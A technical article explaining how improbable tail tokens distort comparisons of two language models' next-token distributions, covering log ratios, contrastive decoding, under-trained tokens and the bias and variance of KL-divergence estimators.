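# How improbable tokens distort measures of difference between language models

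## Next-token distributions, log ratios and the tail

Given the start of a text, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, or piece of text. It generates text by drawing a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. To find out how two models differ, one can run both on the same text and compare the probabilities. Developers do this to see what fine-tuning (further training, usually on narrower data) has changed, or to keep a model close to its starting point while they train it on human feedback. Auditors do it to look for unintended or deliberately hidden behaviour.

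Improbable tokens often distort comparisons of two models' next-token distributions. At most steps, a small share of the candidate tokens holds almost all the probability, leaving perhaps a hundred thousand that neither model would write. The probabilities of these remaining tokens are tiny and poorly determined, but they can differ between the models by enormous factors, which become large differences on the logarithmic scale that most measures use. Measures vary in how much weight they give these tokens, from almost none to nearly all. The right choice depends on the research question, because a shift among improbable tokens is sometimes noise and sometimes the only evidence of what a model has learned.

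### From logits to log ratios

The pieces are tokens: words, fragments of words, punctuation marks, single bytes. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens from a fixed list, the vocabulary. For a given context (the text so far) the model computes a vector, the hidden state, and multiplies it by a matrix with one row per token. That gives each token v a score, its logit ℓ(v). The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

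p(v) = exp(ℓ(v)) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(ℓ(u)) over every token u in the vocabulary.

The resulting list of probabilities is the next-token distribution. Taking logarithms gives log p(v) = ℓ(v) − log Z (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023, *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*). For a given context, log Z is the same for every token. Adding 2 to all the logits also raises log Z by 2, so no probability changes.

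Let p be the model under study and q a reference model with the same vocabulary, usually the same model before fine-tuning. The log ratio of a token v is log(p(v)/q(v)), using natural logarithms and measured in nats. A log ratio of 0.69 means that p gives the token twice the probability that q does, and 4.6 means a hundred times. Contrastive decoding, which generates text from a strong and a weak model, scores tokens by this log ratio.

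Other methods work with logits directly. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for what a fine-tuned model has learned by subtracting the base model's logit for each token from the fine-tuned model's. The two quantities are nearly the same thing:

ℓp(v) − ℓq(v) = log p(v)/q(v) + c, where c = log Zp − log Zq.

The constant c depends on the context but not on the token, so within a context the logit difference and the log ratio rank the vocabulary in the same order. Any distortion of one ranking therefore also affects the other. Their signs can differ, though. If fine-tuning raised every logit by 2, every logit difference would be 2 and every log ratio 0, so a positive logit difference does not by itself mean that a token has become more probable.

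### KL divergence, for one token and for a whole text

The log ratio describes one token. The usual summary for a whole distribution is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(p‖q) = the sum over all tokens v of p(v) · log p(v)/q(v).

KL(p‖q) is the average of log p/q over tokens drawn from p. The average is never negative, though individual log ratios can be, and it is zero only when the distributions are identical. Swapping the models gives KL(q‖p), the average of log q/p over tokens drawn from q, which is generally a different number.

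KL divergence averages the log ratios using the first model's probabilities, so swapping the models can change the result greatly. Suppose q gives some token a probability of 1 in 100 million, p gives it 1 in 100, and the two models divide the rest of the probability in the same proportions. That token contributes 0.138 nats to KL(p‖q) and the others together subtract 0.010, for a total of about 0.128. KL(q‖p) is only about 0.010 nats, because texts drawn from q almost never contain the token.

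A model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for each token given the tokens before it, including a final end-of-text symbol. The log ratio between two models for a text is therefore the sum of the log ratios for its tokens, so small differences add up over a long text. An average log ratio of 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats over a thousand tokens, which means that one model assigns the text about 22,000 times the probability that the other does.

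KL divergence extends to whole texts in the same way, with the sum running over every possible text instead of every token. At a single position, a computer can calculate the exact value by summing over the vocabulary. But there are infinitely many possible texts, and Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that an exact computation should not be expected for neural models. Practitioners therefore sample texts from p and estimate the divergence, often using only the sampled tokens' log probabilities, with formulas called k1, k2 and k3.

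### Where the tail begins

A token is improbable in a given context if it belongs to the tail of the model's next-token distribution. The head is the smallest set of tokens, taken in order from the most probable, whose probabilities add up to at least 99.9%, and the tail is all the other tokens. The 99.9% threshold is a convention. This construction comes from top-p sampling, a method of generating text, which *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) defines in the same way but with a looser cut-off, such as 95%. *Truncation Samplers Are Nested* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) calls the head a prefix of the sorted vocabulary and its total probability the retained mass. Each model has its own head and tail, and both change with every context.

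In most contexts, most of the vocabulary lies in the tail. Llama 2 (2023) had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5 has about 152,000 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models have 201,088, according to a list in *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026). The size of the head varies greatly between contexts. Hewitt and colleagues report that GPT-2 large puts 96% of the probability on "Trump" when a document starts with "Donald", whereas after "The", top-p sampling from GPT-2 keeps more than ten thousand words. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) ran five open models on human-written text and needed an average of 86 tokens to reach 90% of the probability and 211 to reach 95%. With a vocabulary of 200,000 and a head of a few thousand, a tail that holds 0.1% of the probability gives each of its tokens about five parts in a billion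 on average.

Researchers who study text generation have long treated the tail as something to discard. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, the 2019 paper that introduced top-p sampling, called it an "unreliable tail", and *Min-k Sampling* (2026) still looks for a sharp drop in the sorted logits and treats what lies beyond it as noise. Garcés Arias and colleagues found that between 8% and 18% of the words human writers chose fell outside common cut-offs, a share close to the probability that the models had assigned to the excluded region. The tail's total probability is therefore roughly right at cut-offs of 90% or 95%. This doesn't show that the probabilities of individual tokens in the tail, which a log ratio compares, are accurate.

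### Why individual tail probabilities are unreliable

Language models give every token some probability in every context, even where the true chance is zero, partly because the softmax uses exponentials, which are never zero. Training also discourages probabilities near zero, because the loss for each observed token is the negative logarithm of its probability, which grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Hewitt and colleagues describe the result as a mixture of a large share of the true distribution and a small share of a nearly uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary. They describe truncation as an attempt to undo this smoothing. They illustrated the damage with a 5-gram model, which predicts each word by counting what followed the previous four. When mixed with a uniform distribution, the model produced nonsense as soon as it drew a word that its counts did not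 support.

Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that the nearly uniform floor is an idealisation. Finlayson and colleagues start from a more structured source of error, the softmax bottleneck, which Yang and colleagues described in 2018. A hidden state has far fewer entries than the vocabulary has tokens, so a model cannot set all its logits independently, and an adjustment that improves the head also changes the logits of tokens in the tail. Finlayson and colleagues also proved that if a model never underestimates a log probability by more than δ, it cannot overestimate any probability by more than 1 − exp(−δ). Overestimates of log probability have no such limit, because where the true probability is zero, the logarithm of any positive estimate is infinitely too high. A model can therefore be accurate in every probability that affects its output and still have arbitrarily large errors in its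 log probabilities in the tail.

Training data do little to correct such errors. Each position in a training text shows only one next token, and Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) note in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* that contexts longer than a few tokens recur a handful of times at most. Telling a probability of 1 in 100 million from 1 in a billion by counting alone would take hundreds of millions of repetitions of the same context. The training signal also weakens as a token's probability falls. When a token does not occur, the slope of the loss with respect to its logit equals its current probability, so at 1 in 100 million, training barely lowers it further.

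Zucchet and colleagues tested how well models learn such distributions by training small transformers on artificial text whose true next-word probabilities they knew. The models systematically assigned probability to words that could not occur, and the fit was worse in contexts with many plausible continuations. Training on the full true distribution instead of on sampled words improved the fit considerably in those contexts but hardly changed it where only one continuation was possible, which suggests that sampling noise is one cause. A comparison of two OLMo-2 models on natural text showed the same pattern, though it used the larger model's probabilities in place of the true ones. Models also generalise from similar contexts, so tail values are not random, and Zucchet and colleagues observe that shared structure lets models predict some rare contexts accurately. Because a tail probability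 rests on few direct observations, it is mostly an extrapolation, which may or may not be accurate.

Models have little basis for estimating the probability of some tokens, because developers usually build the tokenizer separately, on other data, and it can contain tokens that the model rarely or never sees in training. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp". In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) searched for these under-trained tokens by inspecting model weights, then tested each candidate with prompts that make a normal token very probable. They counted candidates whose probability stayed below 1% as under-trained, and these typically made up 0.1–1% of a vocabulary. Training the tokenizer and the model on different data appears to produce more of them. GPT-J 6B, which reuses GPT-2's tokenizer with different training data, had 200 confirmed cases, compared with 67 in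 GPT-2 XL.

These tokens are never the correct next token in training, so training pushes all their output vectors the same way. Land and Bartolo expect the vectors to end up sharing a direction that yields very negative logits. This is hard to reconcile with a uniform floor. It also suggests that a slight change to the hidden state along that direction, which fine-tuning might cause, would shift hundreds of logits together without changing any text.

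The problem persists. *From Where Words Come* (2026) applied Land and Bartolo's tool to three coding models and found under-trained tokens in each. Many were fragments of variable names in one model and non-Latin words or characters in the other two. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger figures, 11.86% of the vocabulary of Qwen3.8-27B and 17.17% of that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but its criterion is much broader. It counts every token that a model fails to repeat, spell or count the letters of, and a model can miscount the letters of a well-trained word.

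Computers store logits with limited precision, which adds a further error. Rounding depends on the order of operations, so the same weights can give different probabilities in two pieces of software. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) models this as noise of at most ε on each logit. For small ε, it derives a limit of 2ε(1 − p) on the error in the log probability of a token with probability p. This limit is near zero for a nearly certain token and largest in the tail. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, values between 16 and 32 are 1/8 apart, so rounding can shift a logit in that range by up to 1/16. With ε = 1/16, the limit is about 0.001 nats for a token with 99% probability and 0.125 nats for a tail token, a discrepancy of about 13% in the tail token's probability. Under this noise model the divergence cannot exceed 2ε, which is small beside log ratios of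 several nats, although the paper calls the tail "a region of unbounded divergence".

Real systems sometimes show larger gaps than the model allows. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared the software that generates text with the software that trains on it, and found small average gaps but a few tokens with gaps near 1.0, far too large to be rounding noise. Logits can also drift with batch size, the number of texts processed together, so Khanbayov and Kurban ran theirs one at a time. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) found in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that the numerical gap stays fairly steady during training. Running the reference model in both set-ups and comparing the results gives a floor below which differences mean nothing.

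### Three kinds of improbable token

Unreliable values do harm only where a measure gives them weight, and how much weight they deserve depends on what the token could do in practice. Take three tokens, with invented probabilities, and suppose that people put each model in the same context ten million times:

| Kind of token | q (reference) | p (fine-tuned) | Log ratio | Contribution to KL(p‖q), in nats | Expected occurrences, q and p |
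|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model would emit it | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10 billion | 4.6 | 0.00000000046 | 0.00001 and 0.001 |
| Only one model would emit it | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 | 13.8 | 0.138 | 0.1 and 100,000 |
| Rare each time, but it matters over many uses | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 4.6 | 0.000046 | 1 and 100 |

A token that neither model would emit, such as a fragment of a username in the middle of a recipe, has no effect on behaviour, so its log ratio, however large, is useless for measuring how differently the two models act. The log ratio can still be a clue to the training data, since a model fine-tuned on documents about cake may raise the probability of "cake" in contexts unrelated to baking.

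The token that only one model would emit is in the head of p and the tail of q. Its probability under q is unreliable, but this does limited harm. If that probability were ten times too low, the log ratio would be off by 2.3 nats, and we could still conclude that p has acquired a new habit. If fine-tuning had instead removed a habit, the token would be in the head of q, and KL(q‖p) would be the direction strongly affected by the change.

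The difficult case is the rare token that matters over many uses. It lies in the tail of both models under the 99.9% rule, and its log ratio is identical to that of the token neither would emit. Its contribution to the divergence is a hundred thousand times larger than that token's, but still too small to notice in an average over ordinary text. Yet if the token begins a harmful answer, fine-tuning has made such answers a hundred times as common. Kocher and colleagues describe finding unwanted behaviours of this sort, which may appear only in rare or unanticipated contexts, as a central difficulty of auditing. No cut-off on a single distribution can distinguish these tokens from noise, because the distinction depends on their probability multiplied by the number of times people will use the model.

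## Why unweighted log ratios are ruled by improbable tokens

A log ratio does not reflect how probable a token is. If a measure counts every token in the vocabulary once, a token that neither model would write has the same weight as one that both models write all the time, and the improbable tokens vastly outnumber the common ones.

### A worked example

Suppose two models, p and q, share a vocabulary of 100,003 tokens. In some context, three tokens (A, B and C) hold 99.99% of the probability under both models, and the other 100,000 share the remaining 0.01%. Model p spreads that 0.01% evenly across the 100,000 tokens, while q assigns more of it to one half of them than to the other.

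| Tokens | p, each | q, each | log p/q | Contribution to KL(p‖q), in nats | Sum of absolute log ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.154 | 0.1079 | 0.154 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.405 | −0.0811 | 0.405 |
| C | 0.0999 | 0.0999 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50,000 tail tokens | 1 in a billion | 0.1 in a billion | 2.303 | 0.000115 | 115,129 |
| 50,000 tail tokens | 1 in a billion | 1.9 in a billion | −0.642 | −0.000032 | 32,093 |

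KL(p‖q) is 0.0269 nats, and the tail contributes about 0.3% of it. In the last column, which omits the weights, the tail contributes more than 99.999% of the total.

Sorting the vocabulary by log p/q puts 50,000 tail tokens first, all with a log ratio of 2.303, and token A in position 50,001. The other 50,000 tail tokens are at the bottom of the list, below token B. Somebody who read only the first and last thousand entries would miss the shift of probability from B to A, which is nearly the whole difference in what the two models write.

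The unweighted total also depends on how finely the tokenizer divides the tail. If 200,000 tokens shared the same 0.01% in the same proportions, the sum of absolute log ratios would double, but KL(p‖q) and the models' behaviour would not change.

Real next-token distributions have a similar shape. *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (2026) kept the 500 largest logits in each context, at most 1% of the vocabulary, and replaced the rest with a two-parameter curve that falls with the logarithm of a token's rank. Across four model families, the average Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric variant of KL divergence) between the reconstructed and true distributions was only 0.008. The exact values of the replaced logits therefore have little effect on the distribution as a whole, even though these logits make up at least 99% of the entries in an unweighted comparison.

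### "Net-Message" and "unicorn"

The classic real case comes from text generation. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, proposed writing text with two models at once, a large "expert" such as OPT-13B and a small "amateur" such as OPT-125M. Small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more than large ones do, so text that the expert favours much more strongly than the amateur should have fewer of these faults. The method looks for the continuation with the highest value of the contrastive objective:

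log p_expert(continuation | prompt) − log p_amateur(continuation | prompt).

This is the log ratio for a whole text, and in practice the method builds it up token by token.

In one example from Li and colleagues, the expert gave a probability of 0.1 to "1961", a correct next token. The token with the highest log ratio was "Net-Message", which made no sense there. The expert gave it a probability of 3 in a billion and the amateur 8 in 100 trillion. Its reported log ratio is 10.6 (the rounded probabilities give 10.5), far above that of "1961".

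It is no accident that the winner came from the tail. A probability cannot exceed 1, so

log p(v)/q(v) ≤ log 1/q(v).

If q gives a token a probability of 0.99, its log ratio can be at most 0.01. The maximum rises to 6.9 at a probability of 1 in 1,000, and to about 30 at the amateur's probability for "Net-Message". Large positive log ratios can therefore occur only where q is small, and large negative ones only where p is small. Some tokens with large positive log ratios reflect real new habits, because p would write them and q would not, but tens of thousands of tokens that neither model would write can rank just as high.

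The ceiling also explains why a good continuation can get a low score. The tokenizer splits "unicorn" into "unic" and "orn". After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99, and its log ratio is only 0.0006, lower than that of some bad continuations. Unlike the score for "Net-Message", which is misleading both for choosing the next word and for auditing, this low score is a serious defect only for choosing the next word. A score near zero is correct for an auditor because the models agree about "orn".

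Li and colleagues added a filter that admits only tokens with high enough probability under the expert. With GPT-2 XL as the expert, removing the filter cut the generated text's MAUVE score from 0.92 to 0.01. MAUVE measures similarity to human writing on a scale from 0 to 1. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely choices per token, rose from 17.77 to about 200,000, well above the 50,257 that a uniform guess over all of GPT-2's tokens would give. The text still got a perfect score for diversity, because it was so random that phrases didn't repeat.

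The same objective gives sensible scores to text that people or models have produced. On Wikipedia data, it averaged 0.62 per token for human-written text, 0.59 for text sampled from the model and 0.21 for repetitive text, whereas plain log probability ranked the repetitive text highest. Problems arise when a method searches the whole vocabulary for the largest log ratio instead of averaging over tokens that occur in a text.

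Newer methods face the same problem even when they compare a model with itself. *PromptCD* (2026) contrasts a model's outputs under a positive and a negative prompt, and warns of an "amateur correction" pathology, in which a token gets an inflated score because it is extremely unlikely under the negative prompt. *LoopCD* (2026), a method for models that apply the same layers repeatedly, gives a similar warning, and both methods keep the 2022 filter.

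In work on image description, the filter may account for most of the benefit of contrastive decoding. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, 2026) kept the filter but replaced the contrast with random numbers of similar size, and the captions scored as well or better. Chen, Li and colleagues (*CONCOR*, 2026) found that switching on the filter, without changing the contrast, reduced mentions of absent objects in four methods. They therefore assessed the contrast separately by comparing the logits of five named objects for each image, some present and some not. This comparison excluded the tail, and it showed that methods differed in how consistently the contrast favoured the right objects. These experiments compare one model's outputs on clean and degraded inputs, so they provide little evidence about log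 ratios between separately trained models.

### Outliers and sheer numbers

A summary of log ratios can fail because a few extreme values decide it, or because the tail outvotes the head even though no single value is extreme. The difference matters in practice, since the usual statistical remedies for outliers do nothing about numbers. Here are the common summaries for the worked example, first on the three head tokens and then on the whole vocabulary, with each token counted once:

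| Summary | Head tokens only | Whole vocabulary | Main cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log ratio | −0.08 | 0.83 | Numbers |
| Median log ratio | 0 | 0, by coincidence | Numbers |
| Maximum log ratio | 0.15 | 2.30 | Outliers |
| Position of A in the ranked list | 1 | 50,001 | Outliers in a short list, numbers in a long one |
| Variance of log ratios | 0.06 | 2.17 | Numbers, and outliers if extreme enough |
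| Correlation of log probabilities | 0.96 | 0.08 | Numbers |

**The unweighted mean** of log p/q equals KL(u‖q) − KL(u‖p), where u is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary. It measures which model is closer to giving every token the same probability, which is rarely what people want to know. In the example it is 0.83 because q's tail is more uneven than p's. A single outlier barely affects it, since "Net-Message" would add only about 0.0002 in a vocabulary of 50,000. Trimming does not help either, and dropping the highest and lowest 1% of the log ratios in the example still leaves a mean of 0.83. A mean of logit differences also includes the constant c, which has no effect on any probability.

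**The median**, the standard defence against outliers, is unstable here. It is 0, the log ratio of token C, but it would rise to 2.30 if two tail tokens moved from the lower half of the tail to the upper half, and fall to −0.64 if two moved the other way. Either move would shift less than four billionths of the probability. Kocher and colleagues also got noisy or null results from mean and median logit differences when looking for traces of fine-tuning, though they computed these for each token across many contexts, not across the vocabulary in one context.

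**The maximum** can be distorted by a single bad value, and a large vocabulary makes such a value more likely. If two models agree exactly except for independent, normally distributed errors in the log ratios of 100,000 tail tokens, with a standard deviation of 1 nat, the largest log ratio will be about 4.4 nats on average. Noise alone would then produce an apparent 80-fold increase in a token's probability.

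A list of the top-ranked tokens has the same weakness. If one more token in that tail had truly become ten times as probable, more than a thousand of the noisy tokens would probably rank above it, so a list of the top 100 would likely miss it. Repeating the comparison in many contexts, as Diff Mining does, can separate a consistent change from independent noise, but it cannot remove an error that recurs in every context.

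The variance squares each deviation, so extreme values affect it more than they affect the mean, but the sheer number of improbable tokens is enough to distort it. In the example, the unweighted variance is 2.17, and weighting by p reduces it to 0.049. The same choice of weights arises in distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". *Distillation of Large Language Models via Concrete Score Matching* (2025) found that the student also learned improbable tokens well when the vocabulary was weighted more uniformly, while weighting by the teacher's and student's probabilities did well on KL divergence and calibration. The more uniform weighting helped when the student generated text at a high temperature, which flattens the distribution and makes improbable tokens more likely to appear. Equal weights are therefore easier to justify when the model will actually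 sample improbable tokens.

The **correlation** between two models' log probabilities can be misleadingly low or high. In the example it is only 0.08, although the correlation between their raw probabilities is 0.98. Suppose instead that the models have identical tails, with log probabilities that vary by a standard deviation of 2 nats, but p gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.0999, while q gives them 0.0999, 0.20 and 0.70. The correlation between their log probabilities would exceed 0.9999, even though the models would usually write different words. A high correlation over the vocabulary may show only that both models give low probabilities to the same tokens.

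### Contrastive decoding as extrapolation

*Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) offers an account of why contrastive decoding works that also shows why it fails on unlikely tokens. It treats the small model (the amateur) and the large one as two points on a line. If a token's logit rises from the small model to the large one, it should rise further in a still larger model, and contrastive decoding subtracts the amateur's logit to estimate that higher value.

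Their version divides the amateur's logits by a temperature T:

ℓ_CD(v) = ℓ_expert(v) − ℓ_amateur(v)/T.

Suppose T is greater than 1 and each token's logit changes linearly with the logarithm of model size. Then ℓ_CD(v) equals (1 − 1/T) times the logit of a hypothetical model of size

s = (s_expert^T / s_amateur)^(1/(T−1)).

With Pythia models of 6.9 billion and 70 million parameters, T = 2 gives a hypothetical model of about 680 billion parameters. At T = 1.1 the size is about 6 × 10²⁹, and it grows without limit as T approaches 1. The plain log ratio corresponds to T = 1, apart from a constant, so it depends only on the slope of the line and not on how likely the token is under the expert.

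The slope for "Net-Message" is very steep, because its probability rose about 37,500-fold from the amateur to the expert. Another step of the same size would take it to about 1 in 9,000, and a second would take it above 4 before the softmax normalized it. The line depends on two tail probabilities, which are the least reliable values either model produces. At T = 2, any error in the amateur's logit causes an error of the same size in the estimate for the hypothetical model, and at T = 1.1 the resulting error is ten times as large.

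Chang and colleagues also warn that the contrastive score can be large when the amateur's logit is very small, even if the expert's logit is not large. In their example, both models give high probability to "Bees", the obvious answer to a question with clues, but only the expert also gives appreciable probability to "Invertebrate". The extrapolation ranks "Invertebrate" first, although many invertebrates cannot fly. Chang and colleagues call this "obvious blindness". Removing tokens to which the expert gives low probability reduces the problem but does not solve it, because a token like "Invertebrate" can be probable enough to be kept.

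Chang and colleagues suspect that many tasks violate the assumption of a linear relationship. They instead fit curves to probabilities from models of several sizes. Using probabilities keeps a tiny value tiny instead of turning it into a large negative logit. They then trained a new amateur to reproduce the values these curves approach. With Pythia 6.9B as the expert, the method matched or beat the perplexity of Pythia 12B on two benchmarks, CommonsenseQA and LAMBADA, and did much better than ordinary contrastive decoding.

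## Estimating KL divergence from samples

KL divergence largely avoids the problem with unweighted log ratios because it weights each token's log ratio by the token's probability under p. For whole texts, however, practitioners have to estimate it by averaging a formula over samples from p. Improbable tokens can make this estimate unreliable, because most samples contain none of them, yet in some formulas a single one that does appear outweighs thousands of ordinary tokens.

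### Why whole texts require sampling

With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens. The divergence over whole texts does split into next-token divergences:

KL(p‖q) = the sum over all prefixes x of P(x) · KL(p(·|x)‖q(·|x)).

Here P(x) is the probability that a text from p starts with x, and p(·|x) and q(·|x) are the two next-token distributions after x. Each term is easy to compute, but a transformer's next-token distribution depends on the whole prefix, so the number of terms grows as rapidly as the number of texts. Amini and colleagues mention one exception, deterministic finite-state automata, which are simple models whose predictions depend only on which of a fixed number of states they have reached. Many prefixes therefore share one calculation. The exact calculation is computationally hard even for nondeterministic automata, which are only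 slightly more general.

### k1, k2 and k3

Draw a token or text y from p, and let r = q(y)/p(y). The definition of KL divergence gives the first estimator directly:

k1 = log p(y)/q(y) = −log r.

The estimator k1 is unbiased because its average over all possible draws is KL(p‖q). Its value for a single draw y is negative whenever q gives y more probability than p does. The average of a small sample can also be negative, although the true divergence is never negative. When the models are similar, positive and negative values nearly cancel, and the noise can be much larger than the divergence itself.

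Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a blog post whose formulas many training libraries now use, offered two alternatives. (He draws samples from q, so the letters p and q trade places in his version.) The first squares the log ratio:

k2 = ½(log r)².

k2 is never negative, and every draw on which the models disagree raises the estimate. It is biased, but only slightly when the models are close. Write s for log r. The average of r over draws from p is the sum of p · q/p, which is the sum of q, or 1. Expanding r = exp(s) as 1 + s + s²/2 + … then shows that the average of −s, which is the KL divergence, equals the average of s²/2 plus terms in s³ and higher powers. k2 keeps the first of these terms and drops the others.

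Schulman's second alternative uses a control variate, a quantity with a known average that tends to move in the opposite direction to the noise. Since r averages 1, r − 1 averages zero, and −log r + λ(r − 1) is unbiased for any weight λ. The best λ depends on p and q in a way that is hard to calculate. Schulman chose λ = 1, because log r never exceeds r − 1 and the estimate therefore cannot be negative:

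k3 = r − 1 − log r.

He tested the three formulas on pairs of normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means 0.1 or 1 apart. The last row below applies the same formulas to means 3 apart. "Spread" is the standard deviation of a single draw divided by the true divergence.

| Distance between means | True KL, in nats | k1 spread | k2 bias | k2 spread | k3 spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
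| 0.1 | 0.005 | 20 | 0.2% | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 25% | 1.73 | 1.70 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0.67 | 225% | 3.3 | 20 |

At the smallest distance, reducing the standard error to 10% of the true divergence takes about 40,000 draws with k1 and about 200 with k3. At the largest distance, k3 is thirty times as noisy as k1. For normal distributions of this kind, the two are equally noisy at a divergence of about 0.63 nats.

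The reversal follows from a covariance that Amini and colleagues derive. With a weight of 1, it gives

Var[k3] = Var[k1] + Var[r] − 2 · (KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p)).

k3 is therefore better than k1 only if the variance of r is less than twice the sum of the two divergences. That variance is the sum of q²/p over all tokens, minus 1. A token that q favours and p almost never writes adds q²/p, which grows without limit as p approaches zero. The same token adds roughly p · (log p/q)² to the variance of k1, which shrinks to nothing.

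### A token that p almost never writes

Suppose that in some context p gives a token S a probability of 0.0001, q gives it 0.2, and one other token has the remaining probability under each model. S might be the first word of an answer that fine-tuning has nearly eliminated. The true KL(p‖q) is 0.222 nats. S never appears in about 90% of runs of 1,000 draws from p.

| | Value for the other token | Value for S | Expected value | Average of 1,000 draws without S | Average with one S | Standard deviation of the average |
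|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.223 | −7.60 | 0.222 | 0.223 | 0.215 | 0.0025 |
| k2 | 0.025 | 28.9 | 0.028 | 0.025 | 0.054 | 0.009 |
| k3 | 0.023 | 1,991 | 0.222 | 0.023 | 2.01 | 0.63 |

k1 barely changes when S appears in the sample. k2 converges to an eighth of the true value as the number of samples grows. k3 is unbiased, but in nine runs out of ten it gives a tenth of the true value. A single appearance of S adds about 2 to the average, which makes the estimate nine times the true value.

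An identity in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) helps explain this. The expected value of k3 equals the unnormalized KL divergence, which is the sum over tokens of p · log p/q + q − p. The q − p terms sum to zero over the whole vocabulary, so the total is the ordinary divergence, but they change how much individual tokens contribute to it. S accounts for −0.0008 of the 0.222 nats under k1 and for 0.199 under k3, so k3 assigns 90% of the divergence to a token that a thousand draws usually miss. In general, if a sample misses tokens that together have probability m under q, its k3 average will be about m too low.

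The usual error bars do not reveal the problem. When the sample does not contain S, all thousand k3 values are identical, so the standard error is zero. A better check is the average of r, which should be close to 1. In this example, it is 0.80 when S is absent and 2.80 when S appears once.

Setting λ to 1 causes the problem. The best weight here is about 0.004, and because there are only two tokens, it would make every draw give the exact KL divergence. But finding that weight requires knowing both models' probabilities for S or having a pilot sample in which S appears. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true KL divergence takes about 12 draws with k1 and 800,000 with k3.

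### An experiment with film reviews

Amini and colleagues compared the estimators on language models. Their reference model was a GPT-2 fine-tuned on film reviews from the website IMDB. They trained it further to write positive reviews, using pairs of sampled reviews that a sentiment classifier had ranked. They then took the first two to eight tokens of 512 reviews as prompts and sampled 4,000 continuations of each from the tuned model. These are their estimates of the divergence between whole texts, with the standard deviation across repetitions:

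| Estimator | Mean, in nats | Spread, 1 text per prompt | Spread, 10 texts per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 6.76 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Control variate, best weight | 6.76 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| k3 (control variate, weight 1) | 6.28 | 2.54 | 0.79 |
| Rao–Blackwellized | 6.76 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

The row labels in the published table are easy to misread. The 6.28 row is labelled "cv", but the accompanying text makes clear that this biased, noisy estimator uses a weight of 1. The row labelled "cv1" apparently uses the best weight, which Amini and colleagues estimated from 1,000 samples. Even that version was no more precise than k1.

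In theory k3 is unbiased, so its mean should also be 6.76. Amini and colleagues attribute the low mean to numerical instability in computing q/p, and the large spread to the variance of that ratio, which can be unbounded for some prompts. The mean could also be low because the samples missed rare texts. If the k1 and k3 rows use the same texts, the gap of 0.48 between them means that r averaged about 0.52 instead of 1. This would happen if the samples missed texts that hold about half of the reference model's probability. That is plausible here because the reference model writes negative reviews that the tuned model avoids. Amini and colleagues trace the extreme values to negative reviews from the tail of the tuned model. Recomputing the ratios at higher precision would help separate the two explanations, because it could fix numerical instability but could not add the missing texts.

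The experiment was not large enough to rule out missed draws. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) showed that an accurate average of this kind of ratio takes about exp(KL(q‖p)) draws from p. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates this result with explicit error terms, one of which implies that an average over far fewer draws will probably be too low. Four thousand draws is about exp(8.3), so k3 would probably be too low for any prompt where KL(q‖p) was well above 8.3 nats. KL in the opposite direction, KL(p‖q), averaged 6.76 nats.

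The exponential rule is only a rough guide, since it works best when log q/p is similar for most texts drawn from q. Token S violates this condition. Its KL(q‖p) is 1.34 nats, so four draws should be enough under the rule, but the explicit error bound stays large until the sample reaches about a million draws.

### Summing over the vocabulary at each position

For a whole text, k1 is a sum of log ratios, one for each token in the sample. Amini and colleagues replace each of these with its average over every token that could have come next:

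Rao–Blackwellized estimate = the sum over positions n of KL(p(·|y₍<n₎)‖q(·|y₍<n₎)),

where y₍<n₎ is the sampled text before position n. In the token-S example, any text that reaches the context contributes exactly 0.222, whether or not S comes next. The estimate is unbiased, because averaging over the next token first and over prefixes second gives the same result as averaging over both at once. It is never negative, since each term is itself a KL divergence.

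The name refers to a standard technique in statistics, which replaces a random quantity with its average given part of the information. Let X be the log ratio at one position. Then

Var[X] = Var[average of X given the prefix] + average of Var[X given the prefix].

Rao–Blackwellization keeps the first term and removes the second, so at any single position the variance cannot increase.

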